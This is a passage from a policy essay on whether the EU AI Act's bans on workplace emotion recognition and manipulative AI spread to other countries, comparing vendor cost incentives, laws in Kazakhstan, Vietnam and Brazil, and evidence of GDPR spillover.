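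Workplace emotion recognition is also easy to turn off only in Europe. Unlike a website, which has to guess where its visitors are, an employer knows where its employees work because it needs the information for payroll and tax.

A contract clause is even cheaper. The vendor can forbid customers to use the scores on employees in the EU and leave compliance to them. But this carries some risk for the vendor, because a footnote in the European Commission's Guidelines suggests that the ban may apply to a company that places a system on the market if the technology is simply capable of inferring emotions. A setting that the vendor controls is therefore safer than a promise from the customer, and some vendors limit such features by territory.

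A cheap switch changes the result of the earlier call-centre example. There, a company with a foreign profit of €40 million a year dropped employee scores everywhere, giving up €2 million of that profit, because a second version would have cost €3 million. If the company needs only a switch that costs €0.1 million a year to maintain, the rule that a company drops a feature abroad when *D + R > L* implies that it keeps the scores abroad unless *R*, the yearly reputational and legal cost of selling them, exceeds €1.9 million.

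| Yearly cost of a second version (*D*) | *R* at which the company drops the scores abroad | Share of foreign profit the scores must be worth for it to keep them, if *R* is zero |
|---|---|---|
| €3 million | Any, even zero | More than 7.5% |
| €1.5 million | More than €0.5 million | More than 3.75% |
| €0.1 million | More than €1.9 million | More than 0.25% |

If *R* is zero and dropping the scores would again cost 5% of foreign profit, only a vendor that earns less than €2 million a year abroad would save money by dropping them. For a larger vendor, the outcome depends on *R*. In the example, *R* would have to be almost as large as all the profit from the scores for dropping them to save money.

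Foreign customers may avoid a product that Europe calls unacceptable. If five clients worth €400,000 a year each went elsewhere, the company would lose more than €1.9 million. A multinational employer may not want to explain to its staff in Ohio why it reads their emotions but not those of their colleagues in Lyon. Employers could also face lawsuits. Technology's Legal Edge warns that such software might mark down people whose first language is not English, or put neurodivergent employees at a disadvantage. An employee who sued over this outside the EU could cite the EU's published doubts about the science.

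But Europe's position on the technology is milder than the word "unacceptable" suggests, because companies there may still use it on their customers. A buyer in Ohio could reasonably conclude that Europe objects more to what employers might do with the technology than to the technology itself. *R* is therefore most likely to be large for vendors that sell to multinational employers, and may be close to zero for vendors that sell to local call centres.

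The low cost of a contract clause can also weaken the sceptics' argument. The developer of a general-purpose AI model probably earns very little from emotion scoring at work, so its *L* is close to zero, and a worldwide prohibition may be simpler for it than a European one. Siegmann and Anderljung describe something similar in OpenAI's 2022 usage guidelines for GPT-3, an early language model. The guidelines prohibited applications that helped decide who could get credit, a job or housing, which the draft AI Act would have classed as high-risk. A specialist vendor whose customers pay for emotion scores has much more to lose from such a clause.

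### Exporting what Europe bans at home

The Act doesn't stop European companies from selling banned systems abroad. Article 2, which Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2 Scope* reproduces, covers what providers sell in the Union but not what European providers sell elsewhere. A software company in Lyon may therefore sell employee emotion scores to a call centre in Ohio, as long as nobody uses the results in the EU. The campaign group AlgorithmWatch calls this "a dangerous loophole". The EU similarly lets companies export some pesticides that European farmers may not use.

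The European Parliament tried to close the gap during the negotiations. Its amendments of June 2023 would have applied the Act to providers that sold systems banned by Article 5 outside the Union, if the provider or distributor was located inside it. An amendment to the preamble called for a ban on exporting these systems, which it said should "equally be deemed to be unacceptable outside the Union" because of the harm they do to fundamental rights. The final Article 2 left the export clause out. Since the legislature considered an export ban and did not adopt it, a court is unlikely to read one into the Act.

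During the negotiations, Amnesty International's *Lawmakers reluctant to stop EU companies profiting from surveillance and abuse* accused lawmakers of a "flagrant double-standard". It said that China had used digital surveillance systems from companies based in France, Sweden and the Netherlands in mass surveillance programmes aimed at Uyghurs. Amnesty repeated the complaint about exports once the text was final, in *EU Artificial Intelligence rulebook fails to stop proliferation of abusive technologies*.

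Other EU law may still restrict some of these sales. Timewell, a Japanese company that writes about export rules, notes that exporters of some high-risk AI may need a licence under the EU's Dual-Use Regulation, which controls certain surveillance technology and goods with both civilian and military uses. Its surveillance controls are mainly meant to prevent repression and serious human rights abuses, so they would probably not affect ordinary call-centre software.

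The lack of an export ban supports the sceptics' view. European vendors, like American ones, can respond to the emotion ban by giving up their European customers and keeping the rest. The omission also makes the practice look less objectionable, because the final Act only keeps these systems out of Europe, whereas Parliament's wording would have shown foreign buyers that the EU considered them wrong everywhere.

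An export ban would probably have protected fewer people than campaigners hoped, because a vendor with no European base or distributor could have taken over the customers in Ohio. Even without a ban, groups such as Amnesty can embarrass a European company that sells abroad what it may not sell at home. But Amnesty's examples involved the persecution of minorities, and a tool that scores how cheerful sales staff sound is unlikely to cause the same outrage.

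### The experimentalist critique

Some sceptics doubt that Europe's market power will shape AI rules at all. *Brussels effect or experimentalism* (Crum, 2025) compares Bradford's theory with Charles Sabel and Jonathan Zeitlin's theory of "experimentalist governance". In this second theory, governments face a common problem, are unsure which policies work and have no central authority to set the rules. Each government sets its own priorities, watches how the others' policies turn out and copies what seems useful. Their rules may converge if some policies prove effective, or stay different if the countries' circumstances stay different. Under this theory, the EU is one of several participants and learns from the others too.

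Crum places the two theories on a spectrum and gives several reasons for putting AI nearer the experimentalist end. The risks are much less certain than those of earlier digital technologies, so no government can be confident that it has found the right rules. The AI market is also likely to be more fragmented than the market for internet platforms, because people can replace one AI application with another fairly easily, whereas they use a social network because other people are on it. Crum also expects intermediaries to adapt AI systems to particular users, and concludes that AI applications are "far from non-divisible". If so, they don't meet the most important condition in Bradford's theory.

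The view that the bans will stop at Europe's borders fits vendors of workplace emotion recognition well. It is less convincing for manipulation, because many separate applications can run on the same general-purpose model. If the model's developer trains it not to manipulate people, applications that use it in every country may become less manipulative, even if the market for them is fragmented.

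Crum also argues that companies want regulation because customers need a reason to trust AI products. That could help European rules spread if buyers elsewhere came to see compliance with the Act as a sign of quality. This might happen with chatbots, whose users benefit from not being manipulated, but it would do less to spread the emotion recognition ban, since the buyer is an employer who may well want the emotion scores.

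The evidence that governments are learning from one another is mixed. Crum cites the statement on inclusive and sustainable AI from the Paris summit of February 2025, which all EU member states and China supported. The statement raised many of the same concerns as the AI Act but did not name the Act as a major inspiration, which counts against the idea that the EU sets the standard. But it is also a weak example of cooperation, because the United States and the United Kingdom refused to sign.

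The critique is weakest on whether other governments will adopt the bans. Much of Crum's case rests on the Act's procedures, which leave many standards for later and would be hard for other countries to copy. The prohibitions are an exception because they set concrete rules, and Crum accepts that other jurisdictions "may well" copy them. If a government did so after studying Europe's experience, that would still be de jure spread, even if the size of the European market played no part in the decision. Experimentalism suggests, however, that governments would copy the bans selectively. One might ban emotion recognition in schools but allow it at work, while another might extend the ban to written text.

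## The view that other governments will carry the rules abroad

A government can copy a ban even if no company would profit from applying it. Some authors who doubt that companies will spread the bans therefore still expect governments to do so. Almada and Radu argue in *The Brussels Side-Effect* (2024) that market forces alone cannot make the EU's prohibitions global. Siegmann and Anderljung agreed about most of the bans, but saw "a decent chance" that other jurisdictions, especially liberal democracies, would prohibit some of the same systems.

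Privacy law offers an encouraging precedent. Foreign legislatures have adopted much of the GDPR. Greenleaf points out that this is one of the most significant forms of the Brussels effect, and that it did not depend on the market mechanism Bradford described.

Bans are also the easiest part of the AI Act to copy. The high-risk rules depend on technical standards, assessment procedures and officials who understand both, and many countries are short of that expertise. A government can pass a one-sentence ban without ever having inspected an AI system. Enforcing the ban is harder, especially for manipulation, so a copied ban may change little in practice.

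### Four routes into foreign law

Siegmann and Anderljung describe four ways an EU rule can spread to other governments. A government may use the rule as a blueprint, accept it in international negotiations, adopt it because companies that already comply lobby for it, or adopt it in return for easier trade with the EU.

#### Copying a blueprint

They expected this channel to matter most for AI. Copying is more likely when other governments share the EU's worry, the EU regulates first, and it promotes its rule abroad. Political scientists distinguish learning, in which a government copies a rule that has proved successful, from imitation, in which it copies before anyone knows the results.

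Kazakhstan and Vietnam both passed AI laws about ten months after the AI Act's bans took effect, too soon to know how well the bans worked. Any copying of the bans so far has therefore been imitation rather than learning from results, which fits poorly with the experimentalist theory.

In 2022, the evidence that other governments would adopt EU rules was mostly that some had borrowed EU language. For instance, New Zealand's AI principles drew on the EU's ethics guidelines, and Singapore used EU language in its national strategy. Such principles are not binding, and Siegmann and Anderljung were unsure that laws would follow. They thought the EU would mainly influence countries with less geopolitical power, and China more than the United States.

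#### International negotiation

The EU has long had a strong influence on international technical standards, though the United States and China now compete harder for that influence in AI. But standards are poorly suited to spreading a ban, because engineers can agree on how to test an emotion recognition system, but whether an employer may use one at all is a political question.

A treaty could settle that question. The obvious candidate is the Council of Europe's AI convention. The Council is a human rights organisation of 46 states, separate from the EU but including all its members. Observers such as the United States, Canada and Japan joined the negotiations. Almada and Radu recount that in November 2022 the EU's governments authorised the Commission to negotiate for the Union, and that its draft instructions were to seek a text fully compatible with the AI Act.

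The convention, which opened for signature in September 2024, does little to spread the bans in Article 5. It has no equivalent article and leaves each country to assess whether some uses of AI need a ban. A government could therefore join and still let employers score their employees' voices. Burns (2024), in *The Real "Brussels Effect" and Responsible Global Use of AI*, notes that the United States has signed, but objects that the convention excludes private companies, national security, defence and research, and offers no substantive remedies. This slightly overstates the exclusion of companies, since each country must address the risks companies create, though it may choose how.

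#### Lobbying by companies that already comply

A company that follows an EU rule everywhere has a reason to want its competitors to bear the same cost. Legislators may also find a rule easier to pass if local companies already follow it. But Siegmann and Anderljung found only one clear case of an EU rule spreading this way. European companies that had joined the EU's environmental management and audit scheme worked with green groups to promote it, and in 1996 the International Organization for Standardization adopted a similar standard, ISO 14001. The heads of Alphabet, Apple and Microsoft have also called for an American privacy law like the GDPR, though a public statement costs much less than a lobbying campaign.

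Whether companies lobby foreign governments to copy the emotion ban depends on whether they already apply it abroad. A vendor that had removed employee scores worldwide would gain from a law that made its rivals do the same. One that had switched them off only for employees in Europe would lose foreign sales under such a law and would probably lobby against it. If the sceptics are right that companies will limit their changes to Europe, lobbying is more likely to slow the ban's spread than to help it.

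The manipulation bans have better prospects. A large chatbot company that already trains its models not to manipulate people might welcome a law that put a burden on less careful competitors. Siegmann and Anderljung thought the most plausible route in the United States was for a state such as California to pass an EU-like law, after which companies that had to comply there would ask Congress for the same rule nationally.

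#### Trade conditions

The EU sometimes gives countries easier access to its market if their rules match its own. Under the GDPR, for example, personal data can flow freely from the EU to a country whose data protection the Commission considers adequate. Japan obtained this status after strengthening its privacy law. The draft AI Act contained no similar provision.

A provision like that would in any case be a weak incentive to copy a ban, because matching rules make trade easier in products that both sides allow. If Kazakhstan prohibited emotion scoring at work, a Kazakh vendor still could not sell the product to European employers.

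These bans are therefore most likely to spread through other governments using the European rules as a blueprint, and several foreign texts can now be compared with the original.

### What other countries have written

Kazakhstan and Vietnam have enacted laws with prohibitions similar enough to the EU's to compare in detail. Kazakhstan's *On Artificial Intelligence* (2025) is dated 17 November 2025 and is now in force, according to The Caspian Post's *Kazakhstan Adopts its First AI Law*. Vietnam's National Assembly passed its law on 10 December 2025, and it took effect on 1 March 2026. *Viet Nam's Law on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), from the government news service VGP, gives a full translation.

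Brazil has only a bill, which the Senate approved on 10 December 2024 and sent to the Chamber of Deputies, according to Senado Federal's *Projeto de Lei n° 2338, de 2023* (2023). In June 2026 the Chamber's president delayed the vote until the two houses could agree on a text, according to Lins's *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado* (2026). A month later, Startupi's *Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal e IA habitará no limbo legal* (2026) reported that Congress would not vote until after the elections. On 1 October the Chamber was still discussing the bill, along with 37 attached proposals, according to Senado Notícias' *Descartada em encontro de EUA e China, regulação da IA é analisada* (2026).

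The table compares the provisions. The Brazilian column uses the wording of a preliminary 2024 Senate text, which Coalizão Direitos na Rede (2024), a coalition of digital rights groups, reproduced in its proposed amendments. The Senate may have changed details before it approved the bill, but Brasil de Fato's *Senado aprova PL da inteligência artificial* (2024) reports that the approved version contains similar bans on subliminal techniques and the exploitation of vulnerabilities.

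| | EU (in force) | Kazakhstan (in force) | Vietnam (in force) | Brazil (bill) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Emotion recognition** | Banned at work and in education | Banned everywhere "without his/her consent" | No specific ban | Not among the bans Brasil de Fato lists |
| **Exceptions** | Medical or safety reasons | Consent, or "cases provided for by the laws" | None needed | None needed |
| **Manipulative techniques** | Subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive | "subconscious, manipulative or other methods" | "deceptive or synthetic elements simulating real persons or events" | Subliminal techniques |
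| **Vulnerabilities** | Age, disability, specific social or economic situation | "age, disability, social status and any other circumstances" | Children, the elderly, disabled people, ethnic minorities and others | Any, such as those linked to age, disability or socio-economic situation |
| **Harm** | Significant, and caused or reasonably likely | Harm or a threat of harm | "serious harm" for manipulation; an aim to cause harm for vulnerable groups | Behaviour harmful or dangerous to health or safety (manipulation) |

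### The emotion ban changes or disappears

Of these three countries, only Kazakhstan specifically bans emotion recognition. Its ban covers every setting, but people can consent to the practice, whereas the EU's ban covers two settings and, with narrow exceptions, people cannot waive it.

Kazakhstan's rules nearly reverse the European position in call centres. A centre in Almaty may analyse its agents' emotions if they have agreed to it, perhaps in their employment contracts, but may not analyse callers who haven't agreed. In Lyon, a centre may analyse callers' emotions if it tells them, but not its agents' emotions, even with their written consent.

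A consent rule protects employees only if they are free to refuse, and the EU doubted that they are. The effect of Kazakhstan's ban therefore depends largely on how strictly the authorities interpret consent. If a signature on a standard contract is enough, the ban will do little for employees, whom the EU's emotion ban was designed to protect. It will mostly protect shoppers, callers and passers-by, whom the EU ban doesn't cover.

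Kazakhstan goes further in other respects. Its ban on determining a person's emotions doesn't mention biometric data, so as worded it covers written messages as well as voices and faces. The law also prohibits the "creation" of these systems on Kazakh territory, not just their operation. Read literally, this would stop a Kazakh company from building employee emotion scoring for export, which a French company may do.

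Vietnam left emotion recognition out of its prohibitions. The nearest provision is a general requirement for stricter risk management in education, which mentions the risks of evaluating and classifying learners. A ministry could use this requirement to restrict software that scores pupils' boredom, or it could allow the software with conditions.

South Korea went further in adopting the EU Act's structure without its bans. Its AI Basic Act, which took effect in January 2026, places duties on "high-impact" systems much as the EU does on high-risk ones, but the legislature passed it without a list of prohibited practices.

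The EU's ban has supporters in the United States. In *Emotion AI will not fix the workplace* (Interactions, 2025), the University of Michigan researcher Nazanin Andalibi argues that American rules should "follow the EU but go even further", for example by covering health care. Andalibi's proposal would remove the EU's biometric limit by treating all data about emotions as sensitive, including what someone writes and what a company infers from posts they like, whether or not the person is identifiable.

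The article draws on a survey of 395 American adults. A third saw no benefit to themselves as employees from emotion recognition at work, and those who saw some benefit still had serious concerns, including about their privacy and mental well-being. Some respondents expected to perform worse because trying to look cheerful to the software would distract them. Interviews with 14 job seekers who had been assessed with emotion recognition found similar complaints. Hypothetical scenarios and 14 interviews cannot measure how much harm the software does, but they suggest that an American legislator could find support for a ban without citing Europe's rules.

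American interest in emotion recognition also predates the EU's ban. Siegmann and Anderljung report that in October 2021 the White House asked for information on biometric technologies that infer people's "mental and emotional states".

### The manipulation bans travel further

All three countries have written some version of the manipulation bans, but the differences in wording would change the outcome of real cases.

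Kazakhstan's version is the broadest. The EU requires "significant" harm, whereas Kazakhstan requires only harm or the threat of it and, judging by the translation, may not always require even that. Its law covers methods that distort behaviour and leave people less able to make informed choices, "or force them to make decisions that may cause harm". A court could apply the harm requirement to both parts of that sentence or only to the second. If it applies only to the second, an online shop that used AI to pressure customers with false countdown timers might break the law even if nobody lost anything important.

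Vietnam's manipulation ban is much narrower. It covers only manipulation that is intentional and systematic, uses deceptive or simulated elements, and causes serious harm. The well-being chatbot in the Commission's example, which drove users to exercise dangerously, would probably be lawful under the ban because it does not pose as a real person and nobody intended to manipulate anyone. A companion app that learned from user ratings to make people dependent on it would probably be lawful under the ban for the same reasons.

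Vietnamese legislators seem to have had impersonation and fabricated events in mind more than persuasive chatbots. They dealt separately with a milder form of manipulation, classing systems as medium-risk if they could confuse or manipulate people who don't realise they are dealing with AI. Providers must notify the science ministry before putting these systems into use. The remedy is transparency, which does little for users who already know their companion is a machine.

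Vietnam's ban on exploiting vulnerable people names groups that the EU's does not, such as ethnic minorities and people with cognitive or behavioural difficulties. But it applies only when someone exploits them "in order to cause harm". A lender that targets poor districts usually wants to make money, and the borrowers' debts are a side effect, so the ban might not apply.

The Brazilian text covers techniques that have either the aim or the effect of inducing dangerous behaviour, so it does not require intent. But it covers only subliminal techniques, and the behaviour must endanger someone's health or safety. A chatbot that openly talked a lonely user into giving away their savings would probably meet neither condition.

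These differences weaken the case for a single global product. A company that meets the EU's standard will usually meet Vietnam's but may not meet Kazakhstan's. If enough countries rewrite the ban in their own terms, companies will have to follow several rules on manipulation that use similar words but have different requirements.

### How to tell copying from coincidence

Similar rules are only weak evidence that one government copied another. Siegmann and Anderljung therefore suggest checking which rule came first and tracing how one could have influenced the other. They add that a proposed law can be influential before anyone adopts it.

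Officials sometimes admit to copying. A former Chinese vice minister of commerce, for instance, said that China's antimonopoly law "borrowed many experiences" from European competition law. A plausible domestic cause for a law, such as a scandal or a lawsuit, is evidence against copying, though it can also be the reason a government looked for a model.

**Kazakhstan** passes most of these checks. Its first three prohibitions cover manipulation, the exploitation of vulnerability and social scoring, in the same order as Article 5 of the AI Act. Legal 500's *Draft Law of the Republic of Kazakhstan "On Artificial Intelligence"*, a commentary by lawyers, says the draft is partly based on the Act.

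An earlier draft was even closer to the EU's rules. Tengrinews' *Kazakhstan to ban creation of fully autonomous AI* reported that it covered methods that "significantly distort human behavior" and restricted real-time biometric identification in public places. The translation of the final law contains neither, though the translator may have dropped the word "significantly". The draft already included the consent rule for emotion recognition, so the legislators seem to have taken the topic from the EU and the solution from elsewhere, perhaps privacy law.

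**Vietnam** is a clear example of the AI Act's influence as a whole, but a weaker example of its bans spreading. The law firm Rajah & Tann Asia's *New Law on Artificial Intelligence Takes Effect on 1 March 2026* finds "considerable influence" from the AI Act and many concepts taken from it. *Vietnam's first standalone AI law*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, calls the law "a clear manifestation of the Brussels effect". These are the judgements of outside lawyers, not the drafters, but the law's structure supports them. Like the AI Act, it distinguishes providers from deployers and regulates systems by risk.

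Some of the wording that other countries' laws share with the EU's is weak evidence of EU influence. Vietnam defines an AI system in nearly the same terms as the EU, but it could have taken them from either the EU or the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). Almada and Radu explain that the EU revised its own definition to match international ones, notably the OECD's.

Vietnam's bans moved away from the European model as the law developed. An early draft had four levels of risk, the highest of which covered manipulative systems and some real-time biometric identification, according to Baker McKenzie's *Vietnam's draft AI law*. In November 2025 the government still proposed a category of "unacceptable-risk" systems, according to Hanoi Times' *Vietnam moves to ban harmful AI systems over safety risks*. The final law has three levels and a separate list of prohibited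 acts, which also covers false content that threatens national security. Legislators also dropped fines linked to a company's revenue, according to MLex's *Vietnam passes first AI law, removes revenue-based penalties*. Without fines as large as Europe's, large foreign companies have less reason to worry about the bans.

In Brazil, the lower house's rapporteur on an earlier AI bill called the EU's efforts the main inspiration for its proposed changes and said the Senate's commission would explicitly consider the EU's approach. The preliminary Senate text looks like a copy of the European Commission's 2021 draft. Like that draft, it covers subliminal techniques but not other manipulative or deceptive ones. Brazil may therefore enact a version of the ban that the EU found too narrow and replaced.

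Brazil also has a domestic source of rules on emotion. In 2024, senators considered a draft of a separate law on protecting children online. The draft would ban emotional analysis in advertising aimed at children. The EU's emotion ban doesn't cover advertising.

**China and the United States** show that governments can restrict manipulative AI without the AI Act. In March 2022 China's internet regulator brought in rules against recommendation algorithms that lead users into addiction or excessive spending. The EU's manipulation ban was then still a draft, and even the final version does not mention addiction. In 2025 Texas banned developing or using AI with intent to incite suicide, violence or crime. Because it requires intent, the Texas ban is much narrower than the EU's.

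California passed a law on companion chatbots the same year, after parents had sued chatbot companies over the deaths of their teenage children. It requires operators to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. This safety duty is specific and has an obvious local cause, and little about it suggests a European model. American states that protect chatbot users are likely to do so for domestic reasons, and the changes companies make to their products in response are not evidence of a Brussels effect.

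On this evidence, the EU has exported the idea of banning manipulative AI to at least Kazakhstan and probably Vietnam, and may yet export it to Brazil. Greenleaf adds Chile to the countries whose legislatures have followed the Act. The ban on emotion recognition has spread less, since none of the three texts in the table contains a special rule for employees and students, the most distinctive part of the EU's version.

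### The side-effect objection

Almada and Radu argue that a government that copies the Act also copies its gaps in protecting fundamental rights, and that the EU's success in exporting its law could weaken the values it hopes to promote. They call this the "Brussels side-effect". Supporters of the Act usually assume instead that it would be good for other countries to copy it.

The problem begins with the EU's powers, which are limited to those its member states have given it and do not include a general power to protect fundamental rights. The Commission therefore based the AI Act mainly on the EU's power over the single market and modelled it on product safety law, which treats a risk as the likelihood of an event multiplied by its severity. That method works for a toaster that might catch fire, but it works badly for harm to someone's dignity, which nobody can put a number on, or for harm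 that builds up from many small intrusions.

Companies also do much of the interpretation. They usually assess their own high-risk systems, and private standards bodies work out the details of the abstract requirements. If other countries copy this arrangement, they will leave those decisions to the same company engineers and standards committees.

Almada and Radu think the side-effect could arise even without new laws, because the EU's reputation for strictness may persuade people that any system that complies with the Act respects their rights. They also worry that the EU risked losing a chance to correct the Act by pressing for a Council of Europe convention that resembled it. The draft convention they examined set out broad principles such as equality, dignity and privacy, and could have made up for some of the Act's weaknesses.

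The argument mainly concerns the high-risk rules and applies less well to the bans. A ban on scoring employees' emotions doesn't leave a company to judge how much scoring they can tolerate. But the bans on manipulation do depend on assessing harm, and harm that builds up slowly is hard to capture in such an assessment. A companion app might cause each of a million users to lose some sleep and a few friendships. It helps that the Commission considers the scale of harm when deciding whether it is significant, but a foreign regulator that copied only the text of the Act would not have that guidance.

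#### The worry about the Global South

Burns's more direct concern is that Europe will export the banned systems themselves, since the Act has no export ban. Burns fears that governments in the Global South will buy these tools for surveillance and manipulation, and that the "real" Brussels effect could be further damage to democracy there.

Burns admits that solid predictions are impossible, and the article's figures don't support any. The EU exported $770 billion of digitally deliverable services in 2022, but that total isn't broken down by industry, so it doesn't show how much, if any, was surveillance technology. The claim that nobody is responsible for finding out is better supported. The EU's AI Office isn't tasked with tracking harmful sales overseas, and without export controls, companies need no licences and so leave no record.

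Another complaint is that countries copying the Act had no say in writing it. Guatemala, for example, has no vote in the European Parliament and no AI law of its own. If it copied the Act, it would adopt rules Europeans designed for their own institutions, and it would need inspectors and technical experts it may not have.

#### Replies

Almada and Radu accept the simplest reply to their argument, that legislatures can change what they copy. They consider the side-effect less likely to arise through foreign laws than through companies, because most countries don't share the EU's limited powers. They mention Brazil's bill, which proposed individual rights that go beyond technical requirements for AI systems. Kazakhstan likewise extended its ban on emotion recognition to settings and kinds of data that the EU left out.

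The objection also depends on what a country would have done otherwise. If it had no rule on manipulative AI and no plans for one, an imperfect copy is an improvement. The side-effect does harm only where the copy takes the place of something stronger. That could happen, because a parliament that has just passed an AI law may not return to the subject for years. Vietnam's narrow ban on manipulation, for example, may remain in place long after its limits become obvious.

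De jure spread would also partly address Burns's concern about exports. The EU's failure to ban exports matters less if the importing country bans the use of the product, as Kazakhstan does for emotion recognition without consent. But the governments Burns worries about are the customers, and they can exempt themselves. Kazakhstan allows other laws to override its ban, and Vietnam exempts AI that serves only defence or security. A copied ban is therefore likely to protect people from employers and app developers sooner than from the state.

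## Evidence from privacy law: what firms did after the GDPR

Both sides of the argument about companies cite the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) as a precedent. Researchers have records of what thousands of websites did before and after it took effect on 25 May 2018, so they can measure its influence abroad better than that of most laws. The GDPR applies to companies that operate from the EU, wherever their users are, and to companies elsewhere that target people in the EU. It does not apply when a company outside the EU deals with a customer outside the EU, so only changes in those dealings count as de facto spread.

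### Microsoft and Facebook

On 21 May 2018 Microsoft (2018) announced that it would extend the main GDPR rights to all its consumer customers worldwide. These rights let customers find out what data the company held about them, correct it, delete it or take it to another service. More than 1,600 of its engineers had worked on GDPR projects. Microsoft later reported that by September about 2 million Americans had used its privacy dashboard, more than in any other country.

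The decision had commercial advantages for Microsoft, which sells software and cloud services to businesses. A reputation for privacy helped it sell those services, and the same announcement promoted its cloud as a cheaper way for businesses to comply with the GDPR. Microsoft also depended much less on advertising than Facebook did.

Facebook's users outside the United States and Canada had contracts with its Irish subsidiary, so the GDPR would have protected almost 1.9 billion people. In April 2018 the company confirmed that it would keep only Europeans under the Irish terms and move about 1.5 billion users in Africa, Asia, Australia and Latin America to its American parent, according to The Irish Times' *Facebook to put 1.5bn users out of reach*. Those users could no longer complain to the Irish data protection regulator or sue in Irish courts. Facebook said it applied "the same privacy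 protections everywhere" and was moving them because EU law required specific legal wording in its notices.

The two companies differed less than they seem to have. Associated Press' *Microsoft pledges to extend EU data rights worldwide* (2018) reported that Facebook offered its new privacy settings worldwide but did not promise European-style rights. LinkedIn, which Microsoft owns, moved its own non-European users from Irish to American contracts in May 2018. Both groups were willing to offer privacy tools worldwide, but both reduced the number of people who could enforce European law against them.

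Facebook's settings were not the same everywhere either. In April 2018, the company said it would use facial recognition only if users turned it on (Frankenreiter 2022, *Cost-Based California Effects*). Europeans did have to turn it on, but it was already on for many Americans, according to a US government complaint. The allegation was part of a case that Facebook settled for $5 billion in 2019. US regulators can therefore punish a company for breaking a worldwide promise, but the promise is poor evidence of what the company does.

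### Which rights Americans received

Frankenreiter's study, which first circulated as "The Missing 'California Effect' in Data Privacy Law", tested whether other companies behaved like Microsoft. It followed the privacy policies of 693 websites from November 2017 to October 2019. The sites included 357 of the most visited in the United States, all run by companies outside the EU.

Many of these sites rewrote their policies when the GDPR took effect. They added almost 20% new text on average in the two weeks around 25 May, far more than at any other time. But much of it did not benefit Americans. Pinterest showed everyone the same policy, which offered the rights to see, correct and delete data only to users in the European Economic Area (the EU plus three neighbours). Amazon rewrote its European policies but did not change its American one.

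Frankenreiter hand-coded a sample of 150 US sites' privacy policies against nine GDPR requirements, seven of which were rights for users. By October 2018 the average policy met 2.98 of the nine requirements for European visitors and 1.23 for American ones. Fifty-two policies met more than half of the requirements for Europeans, but only ten did for Americans.

The study has no control group, because the GDPR could have influenced any website in the world. The timing of the changes still makes other causes unlikely. Frankenreiter also compared the American and European policies of 67 services and found that the European ones gained 13.7 percentage points more new text on average. Since each pair belonged to a single service, differences between companies can't explain the gap.

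*Filling the Void* seems to contradict this. Marotta-Wurgler and Davis (2024) compared firms' American and European privacy policies and found that the two were the same at 75% of firms. They studied 177 firms, according to *Catching Spills*, an NYU Law interview with them.

The results are closer than they appear. In Frankenreiter's sample, 92 of the 150 sites, or 61%, also treated Americans and Europeans alike. But at least 82 of those 92 met fewer than half of the requirements for either group. A company with a shared policy may therefore have given few rights to anyone rather than extending European rights to everyone. Davis similarly says in the interview that many American policies still fall short of the GDPR and that compliance is imperfect even in Europe.

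The studies disagree more about why some companies extended European rights beyond Europe. Marotta-Wurgler and Davis conclude that their findings fit the cost theory, in which a company avoids running different standards across its business. Frankenreiter doubts that theory. If the cost of a second version were decisive, the companies most likely to treat everyone alike should be those with many European users and small ones, which can least afford two systems. Among the 70 sites that had strengthened their policies, the share of European visitors made no clear difference, and larger sites were more likely than small ones to extend the new rights to Americans.

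The type of business mattered too. In Frankenreiter's model, an online shop with 22 million monthly visits had a 23.5% chance of adopting a uniform policy, and a dating site of the same size had an 80.6% chance. Dating sites have no obvious difficulty telling Americans from Europeans, but their customers have strong reasons to care about privacy. The largest companies may instead have wanted to persuade American politicians that no new privacy law was needed.

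Under the rule that a company drops a feature abroad when *D + R > L*, these results suggest that reputation (*R*) often mattered more than the cost of a second version (*D*). But seventy sites are too few to dismiss *D*, and privacy policies are a hard test for the cost theory because a company can limit a right to Europeans by adding a few words to a document. A change to how its website works may be harder to limit to them.

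### What happened to the code

Peukert, Bechtold and colleagues (2022), in *Regulatory Spillovers and Data Governance*, studied how websites worked rather than what their operators promised. They followed 110,706 sites from May 2017 to November 2018 and counted how many outside domains each home page contacted when it loaded. Websites contact these domains to show advertisements, measure traffic or embed videos, and the third parties that run them can use the contact to collect data about visitors.

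For each of four groups of sites, the researchers estimated how far the number dropped when the GDPR took effect, allowing for each site's usual level and for the trends before and after.

| Location of website | Location of audience | Does the GDPR apply? | Change in third-party domains | Change in third-party domains that set cookies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU | EU | Yes | −7.6% | −10.4% |
| EU | Outside the EU | Yes | −4.9% | −6.5% |
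| Outside the EU | EU | Yes | −4.5% | −7.0% |
| Outside the EU | Outside the EU | No | −2.2% | −3.1% |

The bottom row is the strongest evidence that the GDPR changed companies' conduct where it did not apply. But the drop there was less than a third as large as among European sites with European audiences, and it soon disappeared. By mid-November 2018 the sites in this group contacted more third parties than before the GDPR. Their use of third-party cookies also returned to its earlier level by October. Cookie use then fell again in all four groups, but the GDPR probably did not cause this later fall, which came around the time Apple and Firefox released browsers that blocked tracking cookies.

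Some of the effect in the bottom row may reflect the GDPR's extraterritorial reach rather than its spread. Peukert and colleagues inferred a site's audience from its domain name, language and visitor rankings, and the rankings were incomplete, so a few of these sites may have had enough European visitors to fall under the GDPR. Their owners may also have been unsure whether it applied to them. A company that removes a tracker in case the law covers it is reacting to that reach, even if a court would have ruled that the law didn't apply.

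This study also cannot support strong causal claims, the researchers say, because it had no comparison group of websites that the GDPR could not have affected. They did check one rival explanation, the Cambridge Analytica scandal of March 2018, in which a political consultancy had obtained Facebook users' data. Websites cut their contact with Facebook's servers much more sharply after the GDPR took effect than after the scandal broke.

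*The Impact of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) on Online Tracking* (2024) instead used American visitors to non-European sites as a control group. It found the largest effect for European visitors to European sites, and concluded that the GDPR mainly affected dealings between Europeans and European publishers. If the GDPR had reduced tracking everywhere, tracking in the control group would have fallen too, and the comparison would have understated the effect. Peukert and colleagues' method has the opposite weakness, because it could attribute to the GDPR a worldwide change that had some other cause. Both studies found much more change inside Europe than outside, so the spillover was probably real but small.

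After the GDPR took effect, visits by people outside the EU fell by about 10% on European websites and rose by about 11% on other websites, according to figures in *The Impact of the General Data Protection Regulation on Online Usage Behavior* (2024). If every website had applied the GDPR to everyone, the two changes should have been similar. This is a rougher test, because the figures are simple before-and-after totals and some people may have switched from one kind of site to the other. The figures are evidence against complete spread, but not against the partial spread that Peukert and colleagues found.

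### Later evidence from cookie banners

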